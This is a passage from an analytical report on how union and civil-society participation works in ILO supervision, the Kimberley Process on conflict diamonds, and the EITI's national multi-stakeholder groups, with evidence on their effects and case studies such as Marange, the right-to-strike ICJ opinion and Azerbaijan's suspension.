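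Ma's comparison of ratification with complaints is also uneven because ratification happens once, reports on complaints can arrive every year, and Ma analysed the two with different methods. To partly address this, Ma tested 1,651 direct requests from the experts, which also arrive irregularly, and found no improvement after them. This suggests that timing does not explain why complaints work. But direct requests mostly concern technical matters, so they are a weak substitute for complaints about, for example, the police arresting a union leader.

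The study still fits the earlier research better than one might expect. Ma cites a later paper by Boockmann (2010), on minimum-age conventions, and one by Peksen and Blanton (2017), on worker rights, among those that found ILO conventions did little for workers or even worsened their treatment. Both papers are about conventions rather than complaints. If ratification mostly improves laws, a study of whether children work or go to school could easily find no effect. Worse treatment after ratification is harder to explain. Some governments may ratify to deflect criticism, or ratification may bring more scrutiny, so observers record abuses they used to miss.

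Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg (2021) found, by Ma's account, that severe restrictions on labour rights became less common after ILO reports exposed treaty violations. They did not separate law from practice, so their result could reflect new statutes. It is also possible that the experts' published criticism changes practice after all, and that Ma missed this by using ratification as a proxy for all their work.

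These studies make it likely that ILO supervision improves laws and plausible that complaints improve practice a little, but they provide less evidence about why. The Committee on Freedom of Association differs from the Committee of Experts in both who supplies the information and who judges it. Six of its members come from the employers' group and six from the workers' group, and it normally decides by consensus. A government can dismiss a union's accusation as propaganda more easily than a finding that employers and other governments have accepted. Ma's data cannot separate the effects of the right to complain from those of the committee's composition.

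A little evidence from elsewhere suggests that complaints can work without such judges. Ma counts a 2024 study by Schoner among those that found improvements in behaviour. It examined individuals' petitions to the UN's human rights treaty bodies, whose members are independent experts. Even so, a union's seat probably makes its complaints more effective, because workers' members can keep a case on the agenda for years, whereas an individual petitioner has no colleague on the committee to do so.

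### The dispute over the right to strike

Seats in the supervisory system also gave employers the power to obstruct it. Convention 87 does not mention strikes. In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights, in a case about the British colony of Jamaica. The Committee of Experts suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention, and by 1992 it had concluded that the convention covers strikes. From 1989 the employers' delegates objected to this reading and to the experts' authority to interpret the convention at all.

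At the 2012 conference the employers refused to discuss any case that involved the right to strike. The committee that reviews the experts' observations needs its employer and worker members to agree on a list of cases, and they didn't, so it discussed none that year. Governments accused of unrelated violations, such as forced labour, escaped public questioning too. The committee resumed work in 2013 but has since left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention 87. Ma's data end in 2012, so they can't show whether supervision has worked as well since.

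In 2013 the employers argued that only the International Court of Justice could interpret ILO conventions. In July 2023 the chair of the workers' group acted on that argument by asking the Governing Body to refer the dispute to the Court, along with a second question about whether the Committee of Experts may interpret the convention and define the limits of the right to strike. The Governing Body dropped the second question and referred the first to the Court in November 2023.

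The Court normally hears from states and intergovernmental organizations. In this case it also invited six organizations with consultative status at the ILO, including the International Organisation of Employers and the International Trade Union Confederation, to submit written statements. Several also spoke at the October 2025 hearings. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* lists over twenty states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, that argued the convention protects strikes. One participant asked the Court not to answer, arguing that a ruling would decide a dispute between employers and workers without the consent of both and endanger their dialogue. The Court replied that the ILO had already tried and failed to settle the matter itself.

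On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It reasoned that the convention lets unions organize their "activities", that a strike is an activity in the ordinary sense, and that nothing in the text excludes it. Most ratifying states accepted the supervisory committees' reading, but some opposed it, so the Court could not treat that reading as an agreed interpretation. It still gave "great weight" to the committees' statements as confirmation of its own reading.

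Some participants wanted the Court to give special weight to the convention's drafting records because employers and workers had helped write it. The Court declined and applied the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, under which such records are only a supplementary aid. The records were also inconclusive. Employers and workers at the ILO therefore help decide what a convention says, but their part in the drafting gives their later views of its meaning no special legal force.

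Vogt, a union-side lawyer, welcomed in *The ICJ upholds a right to strike under Convention No. 87* an answer that workers' organizations had awaited for fourteen years. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, accepted the outcome but criticized the Court's treatment of state consent. Employers can still contest much, because the Court did not define the right's content, limits or conditions of use. It also did not rule on the experts' authority, because the Governing Body had removed that question. The Governing Body was due to consider follow-up in November 2026, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's short account of the opinion, *International Court of Justice*.

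### Measures against Myanmar and Belarus

If a state ignores a commission of inquiry, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the Governing Body recommend "such action as it may deem wise and expedient" to the conference. *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters* (Menashe, 2026) reports that the ILO has used this power three times, against Myanmar in 2000 and 2025 and against Belarus in 2023.

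The first case began in 1996, when worker delegates filed an Article 26 complaint alleging that Myanmar's army forced villagers to carry supplies and build roads. A commission of inquiry confirmed in 1998 that the practice was widespread. The government did little about it, and in June 2000 the conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar to make sure they were not supporting forced labour. The resolution did not oblige anyone to impose sanctions.

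Progress in Myanmar was slow. The government let an ILO liaison officer work there from 2002, and victims of forced labour could complain through that office from 2007. A nominally civilian government took over in 2011 and changed the law on forced labour, and the conference lifted its measures in 2012 and 2013. American and European sanctions had also been in force for years by then, so nobody can say how much the ILO's resolution contributed. The military seized power again in 2021, and in 2025 the conference adopted a second set of measures over forced labour and violations of the right to organize.

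Worker delegates also began the case against Belarus, in 2003, and a commission of inquiry found the next year that the state was interfering with independent unions. In 2007 the European Union withdrew trade preferences because Belarus had not followed the commission's recommendations, but Belarus still did not comply. After Belarus jailed union leaders and dissolved the independent unions, the conference adopted Article 33 measures in June 2023.

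Worker delegates could start both cases because they had seats at the conference, and governments without independent unions at home could not take those seats away. This is an advantage over a system in which only states can complain, since states rarely accuse each other. But the strongest measures came only after years of refusal, and they depended on other governments to apply them. There is no good evidence from either country that these measures change the conduct of a government that is prepared to jail its critics.

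### Enforcement outside the ILO

Menashe responds to the charge that the ILO is "toothless" by arguing that others now enforce its standards. Courts, trade partners and companies increasingly judge states and employers by the ILO's conventions and its committees' interpretations of them, even where a state has not ratified the conventions. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on ILO standards when it recognized a right to collective bargaining in a case against Turkey. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in a 2021 opinion, using recommendations from both committees to define what states in the Americas owe their workers. However, Mexico's Supreme Court decided in 2024 that such opinions do not bind Mexican judges.

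Trade agreements have more force than ILO complaints. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets a government act against a single factory that denies workers the right to organize, and the business can be penalized. In a dispute between the European Union and South Korea, a panel decided in January 2021 that Korea's labour commitments were not limited to matters that affect trade. Korea ratified Conventions 87 and 98 that April, though its government had sought ratification before the panel ruled.

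This account would help explain Ma's results. A report on a complaint is more useful if a customs officer or a foreign ministry reads it, and references to the ILO in the US State Department's reports on Cambodia more than quadrupled between 1995 and 2005. But the account would also mean that some of the improvement came from trade pressure rather than from the complaint right. A government that needs no trade concessions would have less reason to respond to a complaint.

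Most of Menashe's evidence shows that courts, treaties and company codes cite ILO standards more often, not whether workers are better treated as a result. Outside enforcers also have their own priorities and rules. In 2017 a panel under a trade agreement between the United States and Central American countries found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws, but the United States lost because it had not proved that this gave Guatemala a competitive advantage. Unions that took the same facts to the Committee on Freedom of Association would not have had to prove a competitive advantage, but they could have won at most a recommendation.

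## Civil society without a vote in the Kimberley Process on diamonds

Members of the Kimberley Process may not trade rough (uncut) diamonds with countries outside it, so a country that loses its membership loses its legal market, a penalty the ILO lacks. Campaign groups did much to bring the scheme about, and they still attend its meetings and join its inspections, but its rules have never given them a vote.

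### From a campaign to a certificate

In the 1990s rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo paid for their wars partly with diamonds. These were alluvial diamonds, which lie in gravel close to the surface, where people can dig for them with simple tools, and are spread over areas too large to guard. Smillie (2005), in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*, put these "conflict diamonds" at up to 15 percent of world production in the late 1990s, which was worth about $10 billion a year. Smillie worked for Partnership Africa Canada, one of the two groups that led the campaign against the trade.

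In 1998 the UN Security Council banned purchases of Angolan diamonds without a certificate from the Angolan government. Smugglers exported the stones through other countries, and Belgian customs data listed diamonds from Gambia and other places that had no deposits. A certificate could work only if every producing and trading country required one.

The British group Global Witness exposed Angola's trade in conflict diamonds at the end of 1998, and Partnership Africa Canada did the same for Sierra Leone in early 2000. Neither group ran an explicit consumer campaign, but the companies could see the danger because diamond rings are luxuries that people buy for sentimental reasons. The diamond industry was also unusually concentrated. De Beers had until recently controlled more than 80 percent of rough production, and as much as 90 percent of rough stones passed through Antwerp, so pressure on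 a few firms and one city could bring thousands of family businesses into negotiations. In 2000 the industry set up the World Diamond Council to represent it.

South Africa called the first meeting in Kimberley in May 2000. Governments, companies and campaigners then negotiated on equal terms through about a dozen meetings. The campaigners wanted a binding agreement with independent monitoring, and the industry wanted the cheapest and least intrusive system possible. The text agreed at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002 was not a treaty. It allowed inspections only with the consent of the state concerned, and it reduced industry and civil society to observers. Smillie writes that the campaigners accepted it because walking out would probably have wrecked the process and led to a consumer war that hurt miners and polishers in poor countries. Privately, they meant to stay only if monitoring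 and statistics improved.

The scheme formally began in January 2003, and each member carries it out through its own laws. The core document, which European Union law reproduces as *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), describes the procedure. Suppose a dealer sends a parcel of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone to Antwerp:

1. The dealer takes the parcel to the Sierra Leonean export office, which has to satisfy itself that the parcel contains no conflict diamonds.
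2. The office seals the parcel in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate giving its weight and value and naming the exporter and importer.
3. Belgian officials check the seal and the certificate, and should open the parcel to compare the contents. They must refuse a parcel that has no certificate or comes from a country outside the scheme.
4. They confirm receipt to Sierra Leone. Both governments also report trade figures, so that analysts can compare one country's exports with the other's imports.

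A certificate's reliability depends on what the export office knows about where the diamonds came from. Even an expert cannot tell stones from different places apart once they are mixed, and in several African countries the records tracing stones from the digger to the export office were weak. A certificate is therefore a government's assurance about its own controls. The scheme also does not cover cutting and polishing, so a smuggled stone is no longer covered once it is cut.

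### What observers can do

Campaign groups take part as the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition. Like industry, they sit in all the working groups and committees but have no vote. Under the *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003), a decision passes if no government present formally objects. The members updated these rules in 2021, but that December the World Diamond Council still described only governments as having a vote.

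| Subject | What the Coalition may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Speak, propose agenda items, submit proposals and amendments | Object formally, which any single government can do to stop a decision |
| Inspections | Provide one member of a review team, normally alongside three governments and one industry member | Visit a country that does not consent |
| Breaches | Report a country to the working group on monitoring | Publish the discussion that follows |

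The annual plenary can revoke an observer's invitation at any time, but that decision also needs consensus, so one friendly government can block it. The Coalition's place is therefore more secure than the wording suggests, and more secure than consultative status under ECOSOC's rules.

Confidentiality is a more serious limit. Participants and observers "should make every effort to observe strict confidentiality" about any compliance matter, and review reports go on a part of the website closed to the public. Campaigners who join an inspection learn more than they would from outside, but may say less about it in public.

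According to *Paddles for Kimberley* (Smillie, 2010), review team members pay their own expenses, and some campaign groups bore a larger share of review costs than most governments did. Norway, Switzerland, the United States and the mining company Rio Tinto later paid into a fund for these groups. This helped, but it meant that a diamond producer was partly funding the diamond trade's monitors.

### Fighting in diamond areas after 2002

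*Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024) is the most careful attempt to measure whether the Kimberley Process reduced war. The study divided Africa into squares of half a degree, about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and used 10,128 of them. Geological and river maps showed that 689 of these were suited to alluvial diamonds, which rivers can carry hundreds of kilometres from the rock where they formed. The study used suitability instead of actual mining because war itself changes where people mine.

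For each year from 1997 to 2013, they recorded whether each square had at least one battle between organized armed groups. Like Ma, they compared changes instead of levels. They subtracted the change since 2001 in the other squares from the change in diamond squares.

Between 1997 and 2000, an average of 8.6 percent of diamond squares had a battle each year, compared with 3.6 percent of other squares. From 2002 to 2005, the scheme reduced the share of diamond squares with a battle by 5.5 percentage points, more than half the earlier level. The two groups had followed similar trends before the scheme.

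| Version of the analysis | Estimated fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 5.5 in 2002–2005, then 6.5 to 7.2 |
| Without Angola and Sierra Leone | About half the main estimate in 2002–2005, then 4.0 and 4.5 |
| Without squares suited to deep mining | 4.4 to 6.0 |
| Allowing for each country's own trend from year to year | 4.5 in 2002–2005, then 3.7 in 2006–2009 |
| Different conflict database | 5.1 in 2002–2005 |

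The researchers removed the squares suited to deep mining to try to rule out the influence of other reforms, which were aimed at large mining companies. They also ran the analysis on squares suited to alluvial gold, which the scheme does not regulate, and found no similar change.

The first row probably overstates the scheme's effect. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in early 2002, months before the members adopted the scheme, and Angola's ended soon after government soldiers killed the rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi. Binzel and colleagues count 2002 as the scheme's first year because negotiators agreed in March 2002 that countries able to issue certificates should start at once. Smillie argued in 2005 that the negotiations alone had helped to cut off the rebels' supplies. That is possible, but a large share of the early decline comes from two wars that had other reasons to end.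 The estimate without those two countries is a safer guide, and for 2002 to 2005 it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

The method also makes it hard to tell whether fighting decreased or just moved. There are almost fourteen times as many other squares as diamond squares, so battles that moved from diamond areas to the rest of the continent would barely raise the average there, and the estimate would be nearly the same even if total fighting had not fallen. The gold result is somewhat reassuring, because rebels who lost their diamond income might have been expected to turn to gold. The larger figures for later years partly reflect more fighting in areas without diamonds.

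An earlier study of minerals and conflict in Africa, *This Mine Is Mine!* by Berman, Couttenier, Rohner and Thoenig (2017), found no substantial effect of the scheme. Binzel and colleagues reply that it focused on industrial mines, while rebels mostly used alluvial diamonds. They add that it relied on mineral prices, which are hard to use for diamonds because stones differ so much in quality. The point about alluvial diamonds is convincing, so the two results do not directly conflict. On this evidence, the scheme probably reduced fighting in diamond areas, though it is uncertain by how much.

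None of this can be credited to the observers' seats. All the major African exporters joined at the start and civil society had the same role throughout, so the study cannot compare countries that had certificates with and without observers. Campaigners also did some of their most important work before they became observers, when they frightened the industry into negotiating. Evidence for an effect of the seat itself has to come from what happened inside the scheme when a country was accused of breaking the rules.

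### Inspections and suspensions

The observers' clearest success came in the first year, when they helped secure a system of voluntary reviews. At Interlaken, governments had agreed to inspections only where there were credible signs of serious non-compliance, and Israel and Australia opposed regular monitoring. Israel feared that campaigners would scrutinize its dealers' accounts. Partnership Africa Canada and Global Witness explained that they wanted to check governments' controls, not to audit companies, and circulated papers on how other agreements were monitored. Shortly before the October 2003 plenary, the campaigners, the World Diamond Council and Israel worked out a compromise to review only countries that volunteered. China, India and Australia then agreed. Once several countries had volunteered, it was awkward for the others to refuse, and by mid-2005 every member had asked for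 a review visit.

Smillie was on the campaigners' side and might be expected to rate their part highly, but his account also credits the European Commission and South Africa, which had begun to discuss peer review themselves. It shows that observers could change the rules by settling the matter privately with the main objector before the meeting.

The scheme's toughest early decision was to remove the Republic of Congo (Brazzaville). In 2004 the country's diamond exports far exceeded its known production and imports. Canada, which held the chair, persuaded President Sassou-Nguesso to accept a review. That May the review team surveyed the mining areas from the air and concluded that local production could not explain the exports. The chair took the country off the list of members in July, and it returned only in November 2007, after another review.

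Campaigners could claim some of the credit, since they had insisted during the negotiations that members publish trade and production statistics, and Congo's own figures exposed it. Without Canada's pressure, though, there might have been no visit.

A less cooperative government could obstruct the process, as Venezuela did. It stopped issuing certificates in 2005, but its miners kept exporting diamonds. Partnership Africa Canada documented the problem in 2006, but the review team did not arrive until October 2008. The government excluded civil society from the visit and never let the team near the mining or trading areas. In November Venezuela announced it would suspend itself for at least two years, and the other members accepted this. According to Smillie, the mining and smuggling continued as before.

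A review could be poor even with an observer on the team. In Guinea, a team of nine spent less than two hours outside the capital. In Ghana, the reviewers missed conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire that UN investigators then found. Smillie's main complaint in a 2010 paper was that nobody followed up the recommendations. He noted that teams had repeatedly found very weak controls in Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sierra Leone, with little progress in seven years.

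### Marange

In 2008 Zimbabwe's armed forces killed and abused people digging for diamonds in the Marange fields, in the country's east. The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Marange's diamonds did not qualify, because the violence came from the government's forces. Members could act only on smuggling and weak controls there.

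A review team visited Zimbabwe in mid-2009. Smillie describes its findings as clear and its recommendations as vague. South Africa and other neighbours defended Zimbabwe, and after a bitter debate the members appointed a monitor whose instructions left out most of the disputed topics. The team's report stayed confidential. That December, Martin Rapaport, a prominent diamond trader who had helped design the scheme, complained that the World Diamond Council had taken part in the visit but had not told the trade what the team found.

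The episode also showed the risk to local informants. In June 2010 Zimbabwean police jailed Farai Maguwu, a researcher who had gathered evidence of abuses in Marange, days after he met the scheme's monitor. He spent more than a month in prison. The observers' rules gave people like him no protection, and the monitor's government, South Africa, was one of Zimbabwe's defenders.

Campaigners supplied much of the evidence and publicity that kept Marange on the agenda, but the formal objections that delayed its exports came from Western governments. In effect, the Coalition could hold up exports only while those governments objected. In June 2011 the chair, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, declared that Zimbabwe could export, and the civil society delegates passed a vote of no confidence and walked out of the meeting in Kinshasa. Their statement, reproduced in part in Business & Human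 Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society expresses vote of no confidence in conflict diamond scheme*, describes a widening gap between how the scheme presents itself and what it does. That November the Western governments accepted a compromise that let exports from Marange resume, and the Coalition could not stop it.

### The embargo on the Central African Republic

The Central African Republic fitted the definition much better. In March 2013 a rebel alliance overthrew the government, and in May the scheme suspended the country. From 2015 the members let it export diamonds from areas that met their conditions, and in November 2024 they lifted the last restrictions.

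The embargo was not a clear success. Partnership Africa Canada traced smuggled stones into neighbouring Cameroon, a Kimberley Process member that could issue certificates. A year after the ban ended, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition argued in its closing statement in Dubai, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), that such embargoes are counterproductive without strong accompanying measures because they fuel smuggling and violence. Campaigners rarely argue that a sanction of this kind does harm, and the Coalition had field researchers in the region. Still, nobody knows how much more the armed groups would have earned if they could have exported legally.

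The inspections that the Coalition helped win have also weakened. Smillie reported in 2010 that members received a visit about once every three years. By 2025, according to the Coalition, some members had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit, others did not submit annual reports, and too many visits had become "tick-box" exercises. The Indian government, which chaired the scheme in 2026, reported six completed review reports and 54 annual reports for 2025. The scheme currently has 60 members.

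### Why two founders left and others stayed

Global Witness left in December 2011, a month after the decision on Marange. It said the scheme had failed to deal with Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, and that most consumers still could not be sure where their diamonds came from. Partnership Africa Canada, by then renamed IMPACT, left in December 2017. It argued that governments' internal controls could not trace a stone to its source, so the certificate gave buyers false confidence. Both groups thought their presence had begun to give the scheme credibility it had not earned.

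Most of the groups that stayed work in countries that mine diamonds, and the Coalition's recent coordinators have come from Zimbabwe, Cameroon and Sierra Leone. The scheme is probably one of the few places where these groups can question their own mining ministries in front of other governments, whereas a group in London or Ottawa has other ways to be heard. The groups that stayed can also still influence the wording of texts. Human Rights Watch declined to join but supported the groups that were trying, as observers, to reform the scheme.

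The disagreement was mostly about tactics, since groups that stayed in the Kimberley Process and a group that left now recommend much the same thing. The International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research group whose staff belong to the Coalition, has since published a critique with the Coalition and IMPACT. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* calls instead for laws that require companies to check their supply chains, backed by independent audits.

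Neither departure changed the rules, and governments went on describing the scheme as a partnership with civil society. IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) reports that India's commerce secretary opened that year's plenary by praising the scheme for bringing governments, industry and civil society together. This supports the suspicion that a seat can give a body legitimacy without giving its holder much influence. But the hosts do not appear to have won the Coalition over. IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) records that, when the 2019 plenary closed, the Coalition told the press that certificates still did not guarantee that a diamond was free of blood.

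At the 2025 plenary, the Coalition said that certain participants were trying to limit its input and its role in oversight. The same week, the chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, rebuked it over a video about a diamond mine in Lesotho. *Closing Remarks by KP Chair* (Bin Sulayem, 2025) describes a letter in which the mine's owner complained that the video's makers had not consulted local officials or elected community representatives, and had not disclosed that the person featured faced criminal charges. If the complaint is accurate, the Coalition was careless. However, the chair had only the company's side in writing, and he placed the letter in a library that is closed to the public.

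### The defence by chairs and industry

Supporters of the scheme point first to how few conflict diamonds remain. In 2013 Susan Shabangu, the South African minister whose country then chaired it, said that 99 percent of traded diamonds were conflict-free, according to SAnews' *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade* (2013). This would be a large improvement on the late 1990s, when Smillie estimated that up to 15 percent were conflict diamonds. But the 99 percent figure depends on a definition of conflict diamonds that excludes Marange's stones, and much of the fall came because the wars ended.

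A second defence of the scheme is that it has no substitute. Bin Sulayem called it the only internationally recognized mechanism for keeping conflict diamonds out of legitimate trade, and listed better digital security for certificates and a more secure future for its secretariat among the gains of 2025. The secretariat is partly the observers' achievement. Smillie recommended one in 2010, and industry, African producers and civil society jointly proposed one during an earlier round of reform, according to Mining Weekly's *World Diamond Council intersessional meeting guides industry*. It now has offices in Botswana. When its funding ran into trouble in 2026, members found a solution at a meeting in Mumbai, which the World Diamond Council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, called "the Kimberley Process at its best", according to GJEPC's *What We Saw this Week was the Kimberley Process at its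 Best*.

These are real improvements, but they were administrative, and governments had little reason to object to them. The definition of a conflict diamond was harder to change.

### The definition deadlock

Campaigners have wanted for years to extend the definition of conflict diamonds to those linked to violence by governments and private security forces. By 2019 the industry also wanted a broader definition, partly to protect the reputation of diamonds, but that year's plenary in New Delhi did not agree on one. Any change needed the consent of governments whose own police and soldiers it might cover.

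Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement even harder. Russia is one of the largest diamond producers, and its stones carry Kimberley certificates because the scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that fund rebel movements, not state armies. At the November 2024 plenary, Russia used the consensus rule to block discussion of the war's implications for the diamond trade, according to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024).

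In 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association proposed new wording. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) describes the version that went to the Dubai plenary that November. It added militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and "other non-state actors" to the list of perpetrators, and "systematic or widespread violence" to the list of acts. The Coalition had pushed for this last phrase for more than eight years and said it had seemed close to consensus.

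The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected the text because it still left out governments. African governments objected that a reference to "state actors" would infringe their sovereignty, and Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, said that treaties never use the term. Hans Merket of IPIS thought the attempt had been hopeless from the start, since the EU would not endorse a new definition that still allowed Russian diamonds to be certified as conflict-free. The old definition also allows this, so the EU's refusal did not change those diamonds' status.

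The Coalition also disliked the omission. Its coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, told the trade magazine JCK that leaving out abuses by governments would lower standards. But the Coalition said vetoes had come "from all sides". Bin Sulayem blamed a "very small minority", counting 30 participants in favour and four against at the ministers' meeting that week.

The same rule also prevented agreement on much smaller matters. In 2009 Venezuela and Zimbabwe each had references to themselves removed from the scheme's annual draft resolution for the UN General Assembly, and China had the references to human rights removed. In 2025 Israel blocked Qatar's bid to chair the scheme, and South Africa objected when the United Arab Emirates offered to stay on for another year. The Dubai plenary ended without a chair for 2026 or an agreed communiqué, though India later became chair.

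The deadlock continued at the next plenary, held in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. VanderLinden asked for an immediate decision at the opening and reported at the close that the definition was still open, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. The Coalition said that members could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds help to finance Russia's war. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) lists the four decisions the plenary did adopt: two on the secretariat's funding and budget, one on the chair's succession and one choosing Armenia as vice-chair for 2027. The World Diamond Council will ask Ghana, the 2027 chair, to reopen the definition.

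Under the consensus rule, a vote would have given the Coalition a veto. The Coalition could have used it to stop the Marange exports in 2011, or at least to make governments offer more. A veto would not have been enough to widen the definition of conflict diamonds, because everyone else had to agree as well. Governments that resent the Coalition's comments would also have had a stronger reason to keep it out altogether, and might have done so.

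Replacing the consensus rule would have had a bigger effect, though it might not have pleased the campaigners. A 2001 draft of the scheme allowed majority voting when consensus failed, but negotiators could not agree on the details. In 2005 Smillie considered consensus a strength, because an important country that lost a vote might have walked away. By 2010, after the Venezuela and Zimbabwe cases, Smillie proposed a simple majority as a fallback, with 75 percent for questions such as suspensions. Bin Sulayem counted 30 for the African text and four against, or 88 percent, so it would have passed easily under Smillie's rule if abstentions did not count. The definition would then have covered private militias and mercenaries but still exempted governments, despite objections from the EU, whose members include Belgium, home of the Antwerp diamond market.

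In Dubai the Coalition called for a serious rethink of how the scheme makes decisions. Members can amend the core document and the rules of procedure only by consensus, so any government that benefits from its veto can block a proposal to remove that veto.

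## Civil society on the national boards of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative

Civil society organizations help make decisions in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), a role the Kimberley Process has never given them. Member governments publish what they receive from oil, gas and mining companies, and the companies publish what they paid, so anyone can look for missing money. Each country runs the scheme through a national group of officials, companies and civil society organizations. If the government stops those organizations from taking part freely, an international board can lower the country's score or suspend it.

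The EITI is a voluntary standard, not a treaty. The British government launched it in 2002 with the backing of campaign groups. Countries, companies and campaigners agreed on its principles in London the next year. According to the EITI's *2025 Progress Report*, 55 countries were taking part that year.

### How a national group produces a report

A government that wants to join must publicly commit to implementing the scheme, appoint a senior official to lead it and set up the national group. The EITI's *Standard* (2023) requires the group to agree a work plan and endorse the application before it goes to the international board. After admission, the country has 18 months to publish its first data, and its first assessment, known as Validation, begins within two and a half years.

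The core of the work is a comparison of two sets of accounts:

1. The group decides which companies and payments are large enough to include.
2. Companies report the taxes, royalties and fees they paid, and government agencies report what they received.
3. An independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, compares the figures and asks both sides to explain any gaps.
4. The group publishes the report and recommends reforms.

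If a mining company reports paying $50 million in royalties but the treasury recorded only $46 million, the other $4 million may have arrived after the end of the financial year, or somebody may have stolen it. The EITI report cannot show which happened, but it gives auditors and journalists a specific sum to ask about.

Members must now also publish licences and recent contracts, which allows other comparisons. Cameroon's report for 2023 put official gold exports at 22 kilograms, while the United Arab Emirates alone recorded importing more than 15 tonnes from Cameroon that year. The mines ministry then introduced new controls on small-scale gold mining. Liberia's national group referred suspicious transactions to the country's anti-corruption commission, which led to an audit of all mining payments from 2018 to 2025.

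In both countries, others had to act on what the group published, and that does not always happen. Fenton Villar, in *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, cites an estimate that reports in Nigeria uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing taxes and royalties. The EITI's secretariat has credited the scheme with helping Nigeria recover almost $500 million. The two figures may cover different years, but the first is about 20 times the second.

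Civil society has a fairly strong formal position in these groups. Any member can put a subject on the agenda, the group must publish records of its discussions, and it is supposed to decide by agreement among all three sides. But the rules do not require the sides to have equal numbers, and a government official leads the work.

### The condition on civic freedom

Publishing accounts achieves little if people cannot safely discuss them, so the EITI's rules forbid governments from obstructing civil society or narrowing public debate about the scheme. Participants must be able to express opinions about it "without restraint, coercion or reprisal". This protection also covers people who are substantially involved but do not sit on the national group.

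Assessors judge a country's record on expression, operation, association, engagement and access to decision-making, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space*. The international board, made up of a chair and 20 representatives of countries, companies and civil society, then decides the country's standing by consensus. Civil society representatives therefore help to judge governments, as unions do on the ILO's complaints committee.

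The board sanctions a country by damaging its reputation, but it cannot stop the country's exports. The effect of a sanction depends on whether lenders, donors and investors care.

### Azerbaijan

Azerbaijan was among the EITI's founding signatories and became a full member in 2009, according to bne IntelliNews' *Financing for landmark gas project at risk after Azerbaijan quits EITI*. Its government published its oil revenues but cracked down on independent groups. In April 2015 the EITI board downgraded Azerbaijan from "compliant" to "candidate", which it had never done to any country. According to JAMnews' *Azerbaijan’s membership in the prestigious international organization suspended*, the EITI wanted simpler registration of grants, an end to travel bans on activists, and access to their frozen bank accounts.

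In October 2016 the EITI board found that Azerbaijan had made meaningful progress overall but not enough on civil society. It gave the government four months to abolish three legal requirements listed in EITI's *Azerbaijan* (2017). Civil society groups had to obtain a document every two years confirming their registration and register their grants with the justice ministry, and foreign donors had to register each grant with the authorities. Officials can use rules like these to close down a critical group without arresting anyone.

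Azerbaijan's government loosened some restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijan Suspended Over Rights Crackdown* (2017) calls the regulatory changes of January 2017 superficial, and the EITI acknowledged progress on the three demands but judged it incomplete. These partial concessions are the clearest sign that the threat of losing standing influenced any government. There is no well-documented case of a government removing all its restrictions to keep its standing.

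On 9 March 2017 the EITI board suspended Azerbaijan, and the government withdrew the next day. Shahmar Movsumov, who ran the state oil fund, called the decision unfair and said the EITI had moved away from its original mission. The complaint had some basis, because the board had found fault mainly with how the government treated its critics. But the standard Azerbaijan had agreed to implement included rules on civil society.

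Eurasianet's *Azerbaijan, Dropping Out of Transparency Initiative, Issues Challenge to Foreign Investors* reported that international lenders had promised to make their support conditional on the EITI's human rights guarantees, and that major gas projects were at risk. That October the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development nevertheless approved a $500 million loan for the pipeline that carries Azerbaijani gas across Turkey. Azerbaijan had found that it could leave with only modest consequences, and its independent campaigners lost the one body where the rules entitled them to question officials about oil money.

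The board has also applied the condition unevenly. It turned Ethiopia down in 2010 because of a law that severely restricted charities, then admitted it in 2014 with the law still in force.

### Hand-picked groups

A government that wants to keep its standing can more easily fill the civil society seats with its allies than loosen restrictions. Governments have tried this with union delegates at the ILO. Fenton Villar reports that the Institute for Multi-Stakeholder Initiative Integrity, a research group, criticized the EITI for letting governments select the members of national groups. Genuine campaigners can also be powerless, for example when they are invited too late to influence a meeting's agenda.

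The current rules address both problems. The invitation to join must be public, each side appoints its own representatives, and civil society members must be independent of the government and of companies. The group must publish its procedure for replacing members and disclose any allowances it pays them for attending, since a generous allowance could be used to keep a member quiet. It must also circulate documents before meetings.

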